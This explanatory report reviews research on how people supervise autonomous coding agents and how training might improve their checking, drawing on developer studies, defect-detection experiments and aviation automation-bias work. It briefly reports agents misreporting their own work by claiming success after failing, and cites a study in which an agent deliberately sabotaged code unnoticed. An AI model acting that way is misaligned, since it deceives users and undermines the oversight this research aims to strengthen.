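# What training improves human supervision of autonomous software agents

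## Supervising a software agent: the work and the ways it fails

A software agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a multi-step computing task, such as changing a codebase or running experiments, with little human input. Supervising one means directing it, following its progress, checking its work and stepping in when needed. Pilots who watch autopilots and process operators who watch control systems have long done similar work, and much of the research on how to train people for it comes from such trades. Hochstein (2026) recounts in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that cognitive systems engineering, a branch of safety science, grew up in the early 1980s around the idea that new automation changes people's work rather than simply reducing it.

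Software engineering is going through that change now. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the codebase in September 2026. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as the daily average for 2024. Both figures come from an amended securities filing that the Chinese financial site 金融界 summarised in *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026) that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August. However, Claude did not operate fully autonomously in any of the work that Anthropic measured.

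Human attention is now the bottleneck. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Hochstein cites the same report as showing that a person in engineering and research, reading 250 words a minute, would need 424 hours to read what their agents produce in a 168-hour week. According to a Korean-language summary of the report, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), agents spent about 80% of the time in interactive sessions waiting for a person's input, while the share of work that went into managing agents rose from 10% to 22%.

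More reassuringly, the same summary reports that engineers deleted or reverted agents' code no more often than code written by people. But engineers revert only the faults they notice, so code with an unnoticed fault counts as a success. Anthropic is also an early case, and other employers may be some way behind.

### The stages of supervision

Descriptions of this work usually start from Thomas Sheridan's framework of human supervisory control, which grew out of automated systems such as aircraft autopilots and industrial robots. It has five stages. The supervisor works out what the system can do and settles the goal, constraints and strategy (Plan), then turns the plan into instructions the machine can execute (Teach). The supervisor then watches it run (Monitor) and, if something goes wrong, revises the instructions or takes more direct control (Intervene). Revising the instructions returns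 the supervisor to the Teach stage. When the task finishes satisfactorily, the supervisor reflects on what happened in order to plan better next time (Learn).

In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 developers with 3 to 26 years of experience to see how well those stages fit coding agents. Each developer brought a task from a current project, small enough to attempt in about 40 minutes, and worked on it with their usual agent while thinking aloud. One fixed order-related bugs in a trading system, and another added movement and dialogue for game characters. The researchers then explained Sheridan's stages and asked the developers to draw diagrams of their own supervision. From the drawings and recordings, the researchers derived seven stages: Plan, Monitor, Wait, Review, Teach, Manual Fix and Update Assets.

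Developers did the first round of teaching the agent while planning, because the agent can act directly on a plan written in ordinary language. The plan sets out the goal, the limits and the test of success. Most developers revised it several times, often with the agent criticising drafts, before work began.

Once the agent was running, developers either monitored it or waited. Monitoring meant reading the agent's reasoning, commands and file changes as they appeared. Waiting meant leaving it alone, which developers insisted was different from monitoring. Some used the time to plan work for another agent, and one mentioned watching YouTube. They moved back and forth between monitoring and waiting, and if they glanced at the run and saw something fundamentally wrong, they stopped it and went back to planning.

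Sheridan counted assessing finished work as part of monitoring. The developers treated it as a separate stage, Review, in which they read the changes, ran tests and tried out the new feature. One described looking for "the gap between my intent and the result", which had not been visible in the plan because the agent had guessed at unstated details. When they found a problem, they either sent the agent a correction (Teach) or made the change themselves (Manual Fix), usually because typing the fix was quicker than explaining it. Both steps lead back to Review.

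The last stage, Update Assets, is optional. Developers record a lesson in a file that the agent will read next time, such as a list of project rules or past mistakes. This stage replaces Sheridan's Learn, in which the supervisor did the learning. The agent's next run may well go better, but the change matters for training because the framework no longer has a stage in which the engineer gets better at supervising.

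Park and colleagues then applied the seven stages to 102 Reddit threads in which developers discussed coding agents. In a sample of 30 threads, they marked 1,114 passages about supervision, of which 366 concerned review, 204 planning and only 73 monitoring. These counts reflect what people chose to write about, in threads the researchers had picked for being rich in such material, so they are a poor guide to how developers divide their time. A recurring strategy was to put more effort into planning in order to supervise less later. Some contributors reported plans good enough to let agents run "for days without interruption". Others handed part of the review to additional agents, often from a different provider, reasoning that each model misses different problems.

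At several stages, developers worried about keeping their understanding of code they had not written. One periodically rewrote a risky function without the agent, "just to keep the map in my head". This is a kind of training exercise, although nobody has checked whether it works for that developer. The framework as a whole is also untested, because Park and colleagues recorded what developers do but did not measure which habits catch more errors. Their 40-minute sessions were also short compared with the runs that the Reddit contributors described, and hearing about Sheridan first may have nudged participants towards drawing something like his stages.

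### Shortcuts in checking

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at the researchers' own company, Microsoft. They identified four forms of oversight. A priori control means setting limits before the task begins, such as listing things the agent may never delete. Co-planning means drafting the plan with the agent and cutting the job into small pieces. Real-time monitoring means watching the agent work and interrupting it if necessary. Post hoc review means inspecting and correcting the result.

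The developers hardly ever monitored agents in real time. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the tasks were small and finished quickly, so developers could wait and check the result. Those who did notice trouble mid-run relied on rough cues, such as a run taking unusually long. One participant found that interrupting a misdirected agent rarely got it back on track, and that it was better to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start over.

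The developers talked about review more than any other form of supervision. It was slow because the code was unfamiliar (one compared it to reading someone else's handwriting) and because each correction could change several files, so they had to read everything again. They therefore took shortcuts. Many judged the agent's work by its plan, assuming it had done what the plan said. They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and they skimmed summaries and method names for anything odd. In areas they did not know well, they simply trusted the agent. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that the code "looked legit".

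Dhanorkar and colleagues defend these habits as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than anyone can fully inspect. The 424 hours of weekly reading at Anthropic suggest that some shortcut is indeed unavoidable. But each shortcut leaves some problems undetected. A reviewer who reads only the plan will miss departures from it, and one who relies on tests will miss every silent defect, meaning an error in an agent's work that passes the available automatic checks. Experimenters have since tested how well programmers catch errors of that kind. The interviews can't show how often reviewers miss these problems, because they record only what developers remembered and chose to tell. They also predate the long runs that are now common, for which skipping live monitoring may be much riskier.

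### How attention and trust fail

Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, had names for most of these problems well before coding agents existed.

People become worse at detecting rare signals the longer they monitor for them, an effect called the vigilance decrement. An engineer following an agent's command log through an afternoon might notice at once when the agent writes to the wrong directory in the first half hour, but miss it disabling a failing test in the third, even though the second event is no harder to see. Developers seldom watch a run from beginning to end, so the classic form of the problem may be uncommon in their work, but approving a long queue of mostly sound changes is a similar task.

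Complacency is checking an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. For example, an engineer who has approved four good database migrations from an agent might only glance at the fifth before approving it, although a bad one could destroy customer records. Research attributes complacency mainly to divided attention. In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that it arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. The Wait stage can create this condition because many developers do other work during it.

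Automation bias is relying on a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. It leads to two kinds of error. An omission error is missing a problem because the automation did not report it. For example, a test suite might pass without testing dates in other time zones, and the engineer never checks how the code handles them. A commission error is following a machine's recommendation when it is wrong. A reviewing agent might advise deleting a function as unused, and the engineer deletes it without searching the repository, where a nightly billing job still calls it. Complacency and automation bias overlap, and Parasuraman and Manzey treat them as different expressions of the same attention problem.

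Their review is also the main reason to doubt that training can do much. They found complacency in experts as well as novices and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. Automation bias, they wrote, "cannot be prevented by training or instructions", and it affects teams as well as individuals. They had read the experiments, so their conclusion carries weight, but it concerns the training that researchers had tried by 2010, with the decision aids of that period. Practice with a system that fails in front of the trainee is different from more hours with one that nearly always works, and showing trainees case by case what they have missed is different from a general warning to be careful.

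Such training should aim for calibrated trust, which matches how reliable the system is on the task at hand. An engineer with calibrated trust might only glance at the result when an agent renames variables across a project, but read every line when it changes the login code, because they have seen it do the first task well and the second badly. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues described a "sense of familiarity" with what an agent gets wrong and what it nearly always gets right. The agent's tone does little to help engineers develop this sense. Another participant estimated that the agent's explanations of its actions were wrong 10% of the time, and said the wrong ones sounded just as confident. Engineers can trust an agent too little or too much, so researchers who study AI advice use measures of appropriate reliance, which count both good advice rejected and bad advice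 accepted. Trust can also become outdated, because a new model may fail on different tasks from the one the engineer got to know.

Training studies use three more terms. Knowledge of results is feedback on whether each of a trainee's detections or decisions was right, such as a message after every practice review showing whether the change contained a fault. Failure exposure is training in which the automated system makes real mistakes that the trainee must handle, as when an engineer practises with an agent that breaks the build or misreads the specification. Transfer is the effect of training on a later task, without the training aids or under different conditions. For example, engineers might learn to find faults in short Python programs with the help of a checklist. The training has transferred if they also find more faults a month later, without the checklist, in a large system written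 in another language. It has not transferred if they improve only on short Python programs, and it is then of little use to an employer.

### Better detection or more suspicion

Measuring whether a course has made someone a better checker is harder than it looks. Suppose an engineer reviews 200 changes from an agent, 10 of them faulty. The engineer catches 4 of the faults, a hit rate of 40%, and wrongly flags 19 of the 190 sound changes, a false-alarm rate of 10%.

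Signal detection theory, a statistical account of how people pick out signals from noise, describes this performance with two quantities. Sensitivity, written d', is how well a person tells faulty work from sound work. The response criterion is how much evidence the person needs before calling something faulty, and it can shift while sensitivity stays the same. In the standard version of the theory, every code change the engineer reads raises some doubt. The levels of doubt form a bell curve for sound changes and a second bell curve, equally wide but centred higher, for faulty ones. Sensitivity is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. The criterion is a cut-off level of doubt, and the engineer flags any change above it.

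Sensitivity follows from the two rates:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a proportion p of the area to its left. For this engineer z(0.40) is −0.253 and z(0.10) is −1.282, so d' is about 1.03.

An engineer could take one of two hypothetical courses. A fault-finding course teaches what agents' errors look like, and afterwards the engineer catches 70% of faults and still flags 10% of sound changes. A suspicion course only repeats that agents are unreliable. After that course, the engineer also catches 70% of faults but flags 30% of sound changes.

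| | Faults caught, of 10 | False alarms, of 190 | Share of flags that are real faults | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4 | 19 | 17% | 1.03 |
| After the fault-finding course | 7 | 19 | 27% | 1.81 |
| After the suspicion course | 7 | 57 | 11% | 1.05 |

After the fault-finding course, the engineer is better at telling faulty changes from sound ones, and d', which measures this ability, rises from 1.03 to 1.81. The suspicion course barely changes d'. It mainly lowers the engineer's cut-off for judging a change faulty, from 1.28 to 0.52 standard deviations above the average sound change.

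Counting only caught errors does not distinguish the fault-finding course from the suspicion course, because both raise the number of faults the engineer catches from four to seven, a 75% improvement. Overall accuracy is an unreliable substitute because so few of the changes are faulty. It rises from 87.5% to 89% after the fault-finding course, but an engineer who approved all 200 changes unread would score 95%. A study needs many sound changes mixed in with the faulty ones, and a separate count of how often people flag each kind.

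More suspicion is sometimes worthwhile. In the example, it catches three more faults but adds 38 false alarms, about 13 for each fault, which is well worth it if one of those faults would have wiped a production database. But an employer can probably get much of that effect by telling engineers to flag more, and where attention is already scarce, 57 false alarms take up time that the engineer could have spent on the next agent's work.

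A small test is also weak evidence of whether any one engineer has improved. An engineer whose true hit rate is still 40% will catch seven or more faults out of ten about one time in eighteen by luck. Ten faults per person can be enough to compare large groups, however.

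## How well programmers catch a coding agent's errors without special training

Few experiments have measured how many of a coding agent's errors programmers catch. In the most direct one, *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (October 2026) gave 36 people each a coding agent and six short Python tasks. Of these people, 23 rated themselves as intermediate programmers, 6 as beginners and 7 as advanced. Each participant encountered only two silent defects, so the results describe the group far better than any individual.

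The tasks came in two rounds of three. Each task called for one function that a gym's booking software might need, such as one that totals a member's charges. The agent edited the file directly. Participants could read and change its code, run it on their own inputs and ask the agent questions. They also had to run pre-merge checks, which are automatic tests that code must pass before it joins the main codebase. They couldn't see what the checks tested, but were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

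In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task and code with a silent defect for another. Its code for the third task failed the checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. After the first round, participants saw the results for their three solutions.

### How many errors they caught

Participants readily spotted the visible failures. They found and fixed only 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (27.8%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51.4%), or 39% overall. The average hides large differences between the six defects:

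| Task | Silent defect | Caught | Average time on task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts | Merged back-to-back classes as if they overlapped | 1 of 12 | 8.7 min |
| Attendance | Dropped members who went to more than one class | 3 of 12 | 7.3 min |
| Equipment | Kept a machine's first status reading, not its latest | 4 of 12 | 7.9 min |
| Waitlist | Kept a member's first-listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 6.4 min |
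| Tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags when sorting | 6 of 12 | 10.1 min |
| Billing | Ignored refunds instead of subtracting them | 9 of 12 | 6.1 min |

The defect in the Conflicts task was one extra character, which turned "less than" into "less than or equal to". To expose it, a participant had to try two classes that share a boundary, such as one from 9 to 10 and another from 10 to 11. Nothing in the pilot sessions had suggested that the defects would differ so much. The 39% therefore depends heavily on which errors the researchers happened to plant, and it can't be taken as the detection rate for coding agents in general.

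It is also only a hit rate. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, measured both rates needed to calculate sensitivity. In their online survey, 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professionals, saw short functions paired with assertions that a language model had written. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a condition does not hold, which programmers can use to check a function's output. About half of the assertions were wrong. Participants recognised 74% of the correct ones but only 49% of the wrong ones.

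Participants therefore wrongly rejected 26% of the correct assertions, which gives a d' of about 0.6. The hypothetical engineer in the earlier example scored 1.03 before any training. Participants also leaned towards acceptance, rejecting about 38% of the assertions when half were wrong. They did worst on a function that returns the items two lists have in common. For this function, 92% of participants recognised the correct assertion as correct, but only 10% recognised the wrong one as wrong. The wrong assertion looked plausible and failed only if one of the lists contained a duplicate.

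Both studies used honest mistakes. In *Coding With "Enemy"*, 94% of developers did not notice that their coding agent was deliberately sabotaging their work.

### Confidence, time and experience

Participants in both experiments had little idea which errors they had missed. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 on 34 of the 43 silent defects they failed to fix (79%). Their average confidence across all the silent-defect tasks, whether caught or missed, barely changed between rounds, from 4.17 to 4.09, although they had just seen how their first solutions turned out. In Kaufman and Murali's study, confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether a judgement was right or wrong. The pattern appeared before coding agents, when Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) found in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* that people with an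 AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, and were more likely to believe it was secure.

An engineer who rechecks only the work they feel unsure about will therefore skip most of the errors. Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better guide. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking almost a point higher for the one they caught. But the ratings were useful only for comparing the same person's work across tasks. People who generally rated themselves as thorough did not spend longer on their tasks or run the code more often than others.

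Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of the extra time must have gone on repairing the defect and testing the repair, so the gap does not by itself show that engineers should take longer. More time also did little to help participants who were looking in the wrong place. They spent longer on Conflicts than on Billing but caught far fewer defects.

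Participants in the assertion experiment didn't have to repair anything, so repair work can't explain why they took longer when they spotted a wrong assertion (123 seconds) than when they accepted one (97 seconds). Catching errors seems to need some extra thought. But participants also took longer when the assertion came with an accurate explanation than when it came with none, and their judgements were no better. *To Tab or Not to Tab* (Hutchison, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that among students using a code completion tool, those who spent longer on suggestions did better on attention checks, while those who accepted more suggestions did worse. None of these results shows that making people slow down would help.

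On tasks where participants in the coding experiment caught the defect, they went without typing for 62% of the time, compared with 43% on tasks where they missed it. They may have been reading the code or thinking through cases. Eye tracking and heart measurements did not reliably show who was checking well.

More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so a couple of defects either way would change those figures noticeably. People who often delegated multi-step tasks to AI agents did no better than people who rarely did. This fits Parasuraman and Manzey's view that simple practice does not cure complacency, and it suggests that engineers will not become good supervisors just by using agents every day.

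The evidence on skill is less consistent than the evidence on use. Kaufman and Murali found no sign that programming experience, Python expertise or experience of writing assertions helped people judge assertions. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, interviewed 15 professional engineers and watched them do security-related coding tasks with an AI assistant. Whether an engineer had entered the profession before or after such tools arrived did not reliably predict how secure the results were. Nobody in the coding sessions mentioned security in their first prompt, not even people who had just described the relevant weakness in the interview. This is a problem for any course that mainly tells engineers about risks, because knowing about the weakness did not lead these engineers to raise it in their first prompt.

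### Where checking broke down

Dissanayake and colleagues used participants' messages, test runs and edits to reconstruct what happened on each silent-defect task. In the Billing task, the code ignored refunds. Participants could discover this by reading the code closely or by testing, for example, a charge followed by an equal refund and noticing that the balance was not zero. They then had to correct the refund logic and test it again. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal the defect, nor would testing a cancelled charge, although cancellations were a reasonable concern.

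| How the attempt ended | Attempts, of 71 |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory checks | 6 |
| Added only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a risk specific to the task, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced output that exposed the defect, but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect, but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Participants did some extra checking in 65 of the 71 attempts, so reminding them to check would have changed little. In 29 of the 43 failures, they never examined anything specific to the task. One participant ran the test cases and the pre-merge checks and said that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". Another pasted the instructions back to the agent and asked it to handle edge cases, which left the agent to decide what might be wrong with its own work. A participant who succeeded on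 the Tags task noticed that the supplied example never mixed upper and lower case, tried mixed-case input, and saw the code fail.

The five people who exposed a defect without recognising it saw the incorrect output and thought it was correct. Working out the expected output before running a test might prevent this, but the experiment did not try it.

Kaufman and Murali saw something similar when they asked ten more programmers to think aloud. In 18 of the 29 cases where participants judged an assertion wrong, they had worked through an input that would break it. In 14 of those 18, they already suspected a fault and were using the example to confirm it. Programmers who test only when they suspect a fault will miss errors that look correct. Intuition played a part in 12 of the 50 judgements, and 7 of those 12 were wrong.

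### After a visible failure

The coding experiment also tested whether a visible failure would make people check the agent's later work more carefully. Overall it did not. Participants caught 39% of silent defects that came before a visible failure and 40% of those that came after one.

However, participants caught the silent defect more often when it came immediately after the visible failure (12 of 24, or 50%) than when a task with correct code came between them (1 of 11, or 9.1%). Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that failure briefly puts people on guard and that a single success relaxes them again. In earlier interviews, one AI user recalled that a citation to a non-existent article "snapped me out of it". If the effect fades this quickly, showing engineers a few dramatic failures at the start of a course would do little to help them later the same day.

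But fading alone does not explain the result. If participants had only lost their extra alertness, they should have gone back to catching about 39% of silent defects, as they did before a visible failure, but they caught one in 11 (9%). Those 11 attempts came from only six people, and even if all were independent, the result would be compatible with a true rate as high as 41%. The difference between the groups was barely statistically significant in a test that accounted for repeated attempts by the same person (p = 0.046). It held after adjustment for task difficulty, but the researchers call it suggestive rather than conclusive. Experiments in process control have tested failure exposure much more directly.

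### What the second round says about training

The catch rate nearly doubled between rounds, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of feedback from that of practice. Every participant saw the results screen, and by the second round everyone had also spent three tasks getting used to the interface, the agent and the sort of error it made. The results screen would be a remarkably easy form of training if it caused the gain. A comparison group that completed both rounds without seeing results would have shown how much of the gain came from practice alone. Researchers studying knowledge of results in long monitoring tasks have used such groups.

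Some of what participants learned may have been specific to the experiment. After failing a task they thought they had done well, one participant concluded that "there might be a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly afterwards. Each participant also saw the three kinds of code in the same order in both rounds, so someone who learned that their second solution had failed had a reason to check the second task closely in the next round, a cue that engineers don't get at work.

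The share of attempts in which participants recognised the defect rose from 31% in the first round to 54% in the second, a statistically clear increase after allowing for differences between tasks. Among attempts that exposed a defect, participants recognised it in 11 of 15 cases in the first round and 19 of 20 in the second. They added checks of their own about equally often in both rounds (92% and 91% of attempts). The share of attempts that tested a task-specific risk rose from 50% to 63%, and the share that exposed the defect rose from 42% to 57%, but neither increase was statistically clear after the same adjustment.

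People may have become better at reading their own test results, or they may just have been expecting something to be wrong. Knowing how often participants wrongly faulted correct code would help to settle this, but the paper does not report it. Suspicion alone could not have raised the score, because participants had to find and repair the actual defect. But it could have made them look harder, and perhaps waste more time on correct code.

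The gain was also uneven. The six people who always had a correct task between the visible failure and the silent defect caught at most one of their five silent defects in the second round, despite having seen their results. Everyone else caught at least 17 of 30. With groups this small, the difference could be luck, but it is a reason not to expect every trainee to achieve the average gain.

Even if feedback did help, the second round did not test whether the benefit lasts or transfers to a large codebase, because it took place in the same session and used the same kind of tasks. Most participants were intermediate programmers, and their average age was 25. Senior engineers might start from a higher rate and gain less. Participants may also have tried less hard than they would at work, where a missed bug has consequences; one said the tasks "felt low stakes".

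### Checking in everyday work

Developers describe themselves as fairly careful. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026 for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Of these, 52% said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 56% said they inspected changes line by line or file by file in a comparison view, and 38% said they used automated tests as a basis for review. Just over half found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code. But 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with what agents produce, which makes the 52% figure look optimistic.

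Besides writing code, agents ask permission to take actions, such as running a command or reading a file of passwords, whose effects may never appear in the code. Of the developers who said they reviewed code carefully, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users of that agent approve 97% of its permission requests. Most requests are probably safe, so a high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness, but it does mean that users rarely practice refusing.

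Knowing about the dangers did not seem to help either. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more requests. This gives a reason to doubt that a course built on cautionary tales would make developers more careful, although a survey cannot show that awareness causes carelessness.

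Logs of real sessions avoid the problem of self-report. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects logs from developers who had agreed to publish their work with coding agents. The collection was first released in April 2026, and by September it held almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 code repositories. Developers interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns (a turn is everything the agent does in response to one prompt). They corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported that something was broken after about 46% of prompts. The April figures were similar, at 5% and 41%.

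Developers often interrupted the agent just as it finished a plan and was about to start work. That step made up only 0.1% of the agents' recorded actions but came immediately before 14.7% of interruptions. Many developers evidently read the plan, as those interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues did. In the survey, 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, but if they do watch, they seldom find a reason to stop it mid-run.

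None of these figures shows how often developers inspect an agent's work, because a developer who doesn't object may have read every line or none. The figures for objections are also approximate, because a language model identified the objections, and it agreed with human judges on 79% of a test sample. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has the same limit. It reports 16,118 episodes in which developers visibly objected to what an agent had done, from 20,574 sessions that included some from SWE-chat. In 23% of the episodes, the agent had misreported its own work, for example by claiming success when it had failed. These counts leave out any false reports and defects that developers didn't notice.

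Security flaws are indirect evidence of the errors programmers miss. Baumann and colleagues ran Semgrep, a tool that searches code for known risky patterns, on the files in each repository before and after every change. Changes introduced 0.47 flaws per 1,000 added lines where an agent had written more than 99% of the code, 0.15 where a person and an agent had both contributed, and 0.12 where a person had written everything.

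Developers who leave all the writing to an agent may also check less, which would fit these numbers. But the three groups are defined by who wrote the code, not by who read it, and people may hand whole projects to an agent when the code is experimental or unimportant. A third of all the flaws are of one type, a reference to an outside build script whose contents can change without warning. The flaws are also not necessarily silent defects, since a team that ran Semgrep itself would have seen them.

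Even the highest rate was only about one flaw per 2,100 added lines. In the laboratory, the agent's code was faulty in two tasks out of three, and participants had good reason to expect errors. Reviewers at work have to stay alert through much longer stretches of sound code, so they may well catch a smaller share of the errors than the participants did. The SWE-chat sessions don't resemble the longest agent runs any more than the laboratory tasks do. Half of all turns by Claude Code, the agent used in most of the sessions, lasted about 20 seconds or less, and only one in a thousand lasted more than 55 minutes.

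## Pilots and simulator operators: practice, warnings and surprise training

Pilots, like code reviewers, have to stay alert while a machine gets nearly everything right, and psychologists have tested ways of training people for this since the early 1990s. The experiments on practice largely support Parasuraman and Manzey's pessimism in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. Instruction has had somewhat better results than their remark that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions" would suggest.

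### More practice with the same automation

Much of the evidence on practice comes from one kind of laboratory task. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simple simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. Participants tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they were supposed to notice the ones it missed. The routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high, for some participants, while for others the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

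After about 20 minutes, people working with constant reliability were much worse at noticing the routine's failures than people working with varying reliability. But when participants only had to monitor the system, they detected failures very efficiently, and reliability made no difference. They could evidently recognise a failure when they were looking for one. They lacked attention, so a lesson on what failures look like would have done little for them.

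*Monitoring Performance and Mental Workload in an Automated System* (Singh, Singh and Saha, 2007) tested whether longer training would help. Eighty non-pilots received either 30 or 60 minutes of training on a similar simulation, with the engine-monitoring task automated, and then flew two 30-minute test sessions. One version of the automation caught 87.5% of malfunctions throughout, while the other alternated between 87.5% and 56.25%. Whenever the automation missed a malfunction, participants had ten seconds to press a key.

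| Share of automation failures detected | Constant reliability | Varying reliability | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 30 minutes of training | 39.2% | 59.0% | 49.1% |
| After 60 minutes of training | 42.5% | 59.2% | 50.8% |

Doubling the training made a difference of less than two percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The range calculated from the test statistic runs from a loss of about 8 points to a gain of about 11, which rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. The longer training did make participants respond faster to failures and manage fuel better, so they had learned the task without learning to look at the engine display more often.

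The automation's behaviour mattered far more than the hours participants spent with it. Participants caught 59% of failures when the automation's reliability varied and 41% when it was constant. They also raised more false alarms when it varied, so part of that gain may reflect a lower threshold for pressing the key. Singh and colleagues do not give the false-alarm rates, so sensitivity cannot be calculated. The varying automation also failed more often overall, and people may watch more closely when failures are common. The 1993 experiment is stronger on this point because some of its participants had automation whose reliability was constantly low.

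The researchers in the 2007 experiment also gave odd instructions. They told participants to attend only to tracking and fuel, but warned them that the automation was imperfect and that they must catch its failures. Anyone who followed the first instruction would have missed many malfunctions, however long they had trained.

Singh, Tiwari and Singh (2009), in *Effects of Automation Reliability and Training on Automation Induced Complacency*, again compared 30 and 60 minutes of training, this time with 120 non-pilots and automation of low, moderate or high reliability. They again emphasised the results on reliability. Constantly high reliability increased complacency, and participants' perceived workload in that condition fell from the start of the test to the end.

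Manual practice beforehand does not seem to help either. Singh, Singh and Saha describe an earlier flight-simulation experiment in which extra manual training did not protect against complacency. In a 1997 survey of the field, Parasuraman and Riley listed workload and the automation's reliability and consistency among the factors that affect monitoring. An employer can change someone's workload, but more practice does not change any of these factors.

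### Taking the task back for a while

Manual work might help more during a session than before it. Under adaptive automation, a task moves between the machine and the person during the work. In *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues considered this as a possible way to keep the benefits of automation while limiting its costs, which include complacency, poorer awareness of the system and difficulty in returning to manual control.

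A brief return to manual control may improve monitoring afterwards, because someone who has just run the engine task by hand has had to look at the gauges and has an up-to-date picture of how they normally move. The developer who periodically rewrote a risky function by hand had much the same idea. But an employer would have to keep scheduling manual work, because reliable automation will erode attention again. That makes adaptive automation more of a working practice than a course. The machine's time savings also disappear while the person is doing its job.

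### Warning people about automation bias

In *Automation*, a report to NASA on five studies, Linda Skitka measured omission and commission errors separately. This separation is important for judging whether instruction works.

In the first study, 80 undergraduates used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them how to respond. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could make mistakes but the gauges and map were always right. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong directive on another six.

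Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong directives, although the correct information was on the screen. Removing the aid would still have been a poor remedy, because students who had it responded correctly to 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those who did not.

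These students underrated the aid, estimating that it announced about 81% of events when the true figure was 94%, yet they still relied on it at the wrong moments. Calibrated trust is a sensible aim for training, but a course that corrected their estimate would have taught them to trust the aid more.

The second study tested instruction directly. Skitka assigned 48 students to work alone and 96 to work in pairs. The experimenters told one group that they could check the aid's directives against the instruments, and another that they must check every directive. They told a third group that they must check, and also explained omission and commission errors, why people make them and how to avoid them. Half of the participants also saw the word "Verify" on the screen with every directive.

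| Instruction | Wrong directives followed, of 6 |
|---|---|
| You can check the aid | 3.84 |
| You must check the aid | 3.31 |
| You must check the aid, and here is how people go wrong | 2.59 |

Students who received the explanation followed about a third fewer wrong directives than those who were told only that they could check. They also did significantly better than students who were ordered to check but got no explanation. Neither the order alone nor the on-screen prompt made a reliable difference. This casts doubt on using a rule that engineers must review everything as a team's main safeguard.

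Instruction, prompts and crew size had no significant effect on omission errors. Participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick likewise reported in the *International Journal of Aviation Psychology* that training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

The difference probably arises because a wrong directive shows the student where to look and when, while an unannounced event gives no such cue. If the aid announces that a gauge has gone into the red, the student can check the gauge at a glance, and a warning may be enough to prompt that check. To catch an unannounced event, the student has to keep scanning all the instruments while working the joystick, and a few minutes of explanation at the start doesn't free up the attention this takes.

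Skitka does not report how often students in each group ignored correct directives, so the explanation may have reduced commission errors only by making students more suspicious of the aid in general. The students also began the test soon after the instruction, so the experiment didn't test whether the effect would last through a week of normal work with an aid that was usually right.

Instruction reduced commission errors but did not eliminate them, since students who had heard the full explanation still followed 43% of the wrong directives. Parasuraman and Manzey's wording is therefore correct if "prevented" means eliminated, but it is easy to misread as a claim that instruction achieves nothing. Process-control experiments in which trainees encountered an aid's actual mistakes are another reason to qualify their wording.

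#### A second pair of eyes

Pairs made as many errors of both kinds as people working alone. Skitka had thought pairs might do better because two people have twice the chance of noticing a problem, but also that they might not, because people tend to put in less effort when they share responsibility, which psychologists call social loafing.

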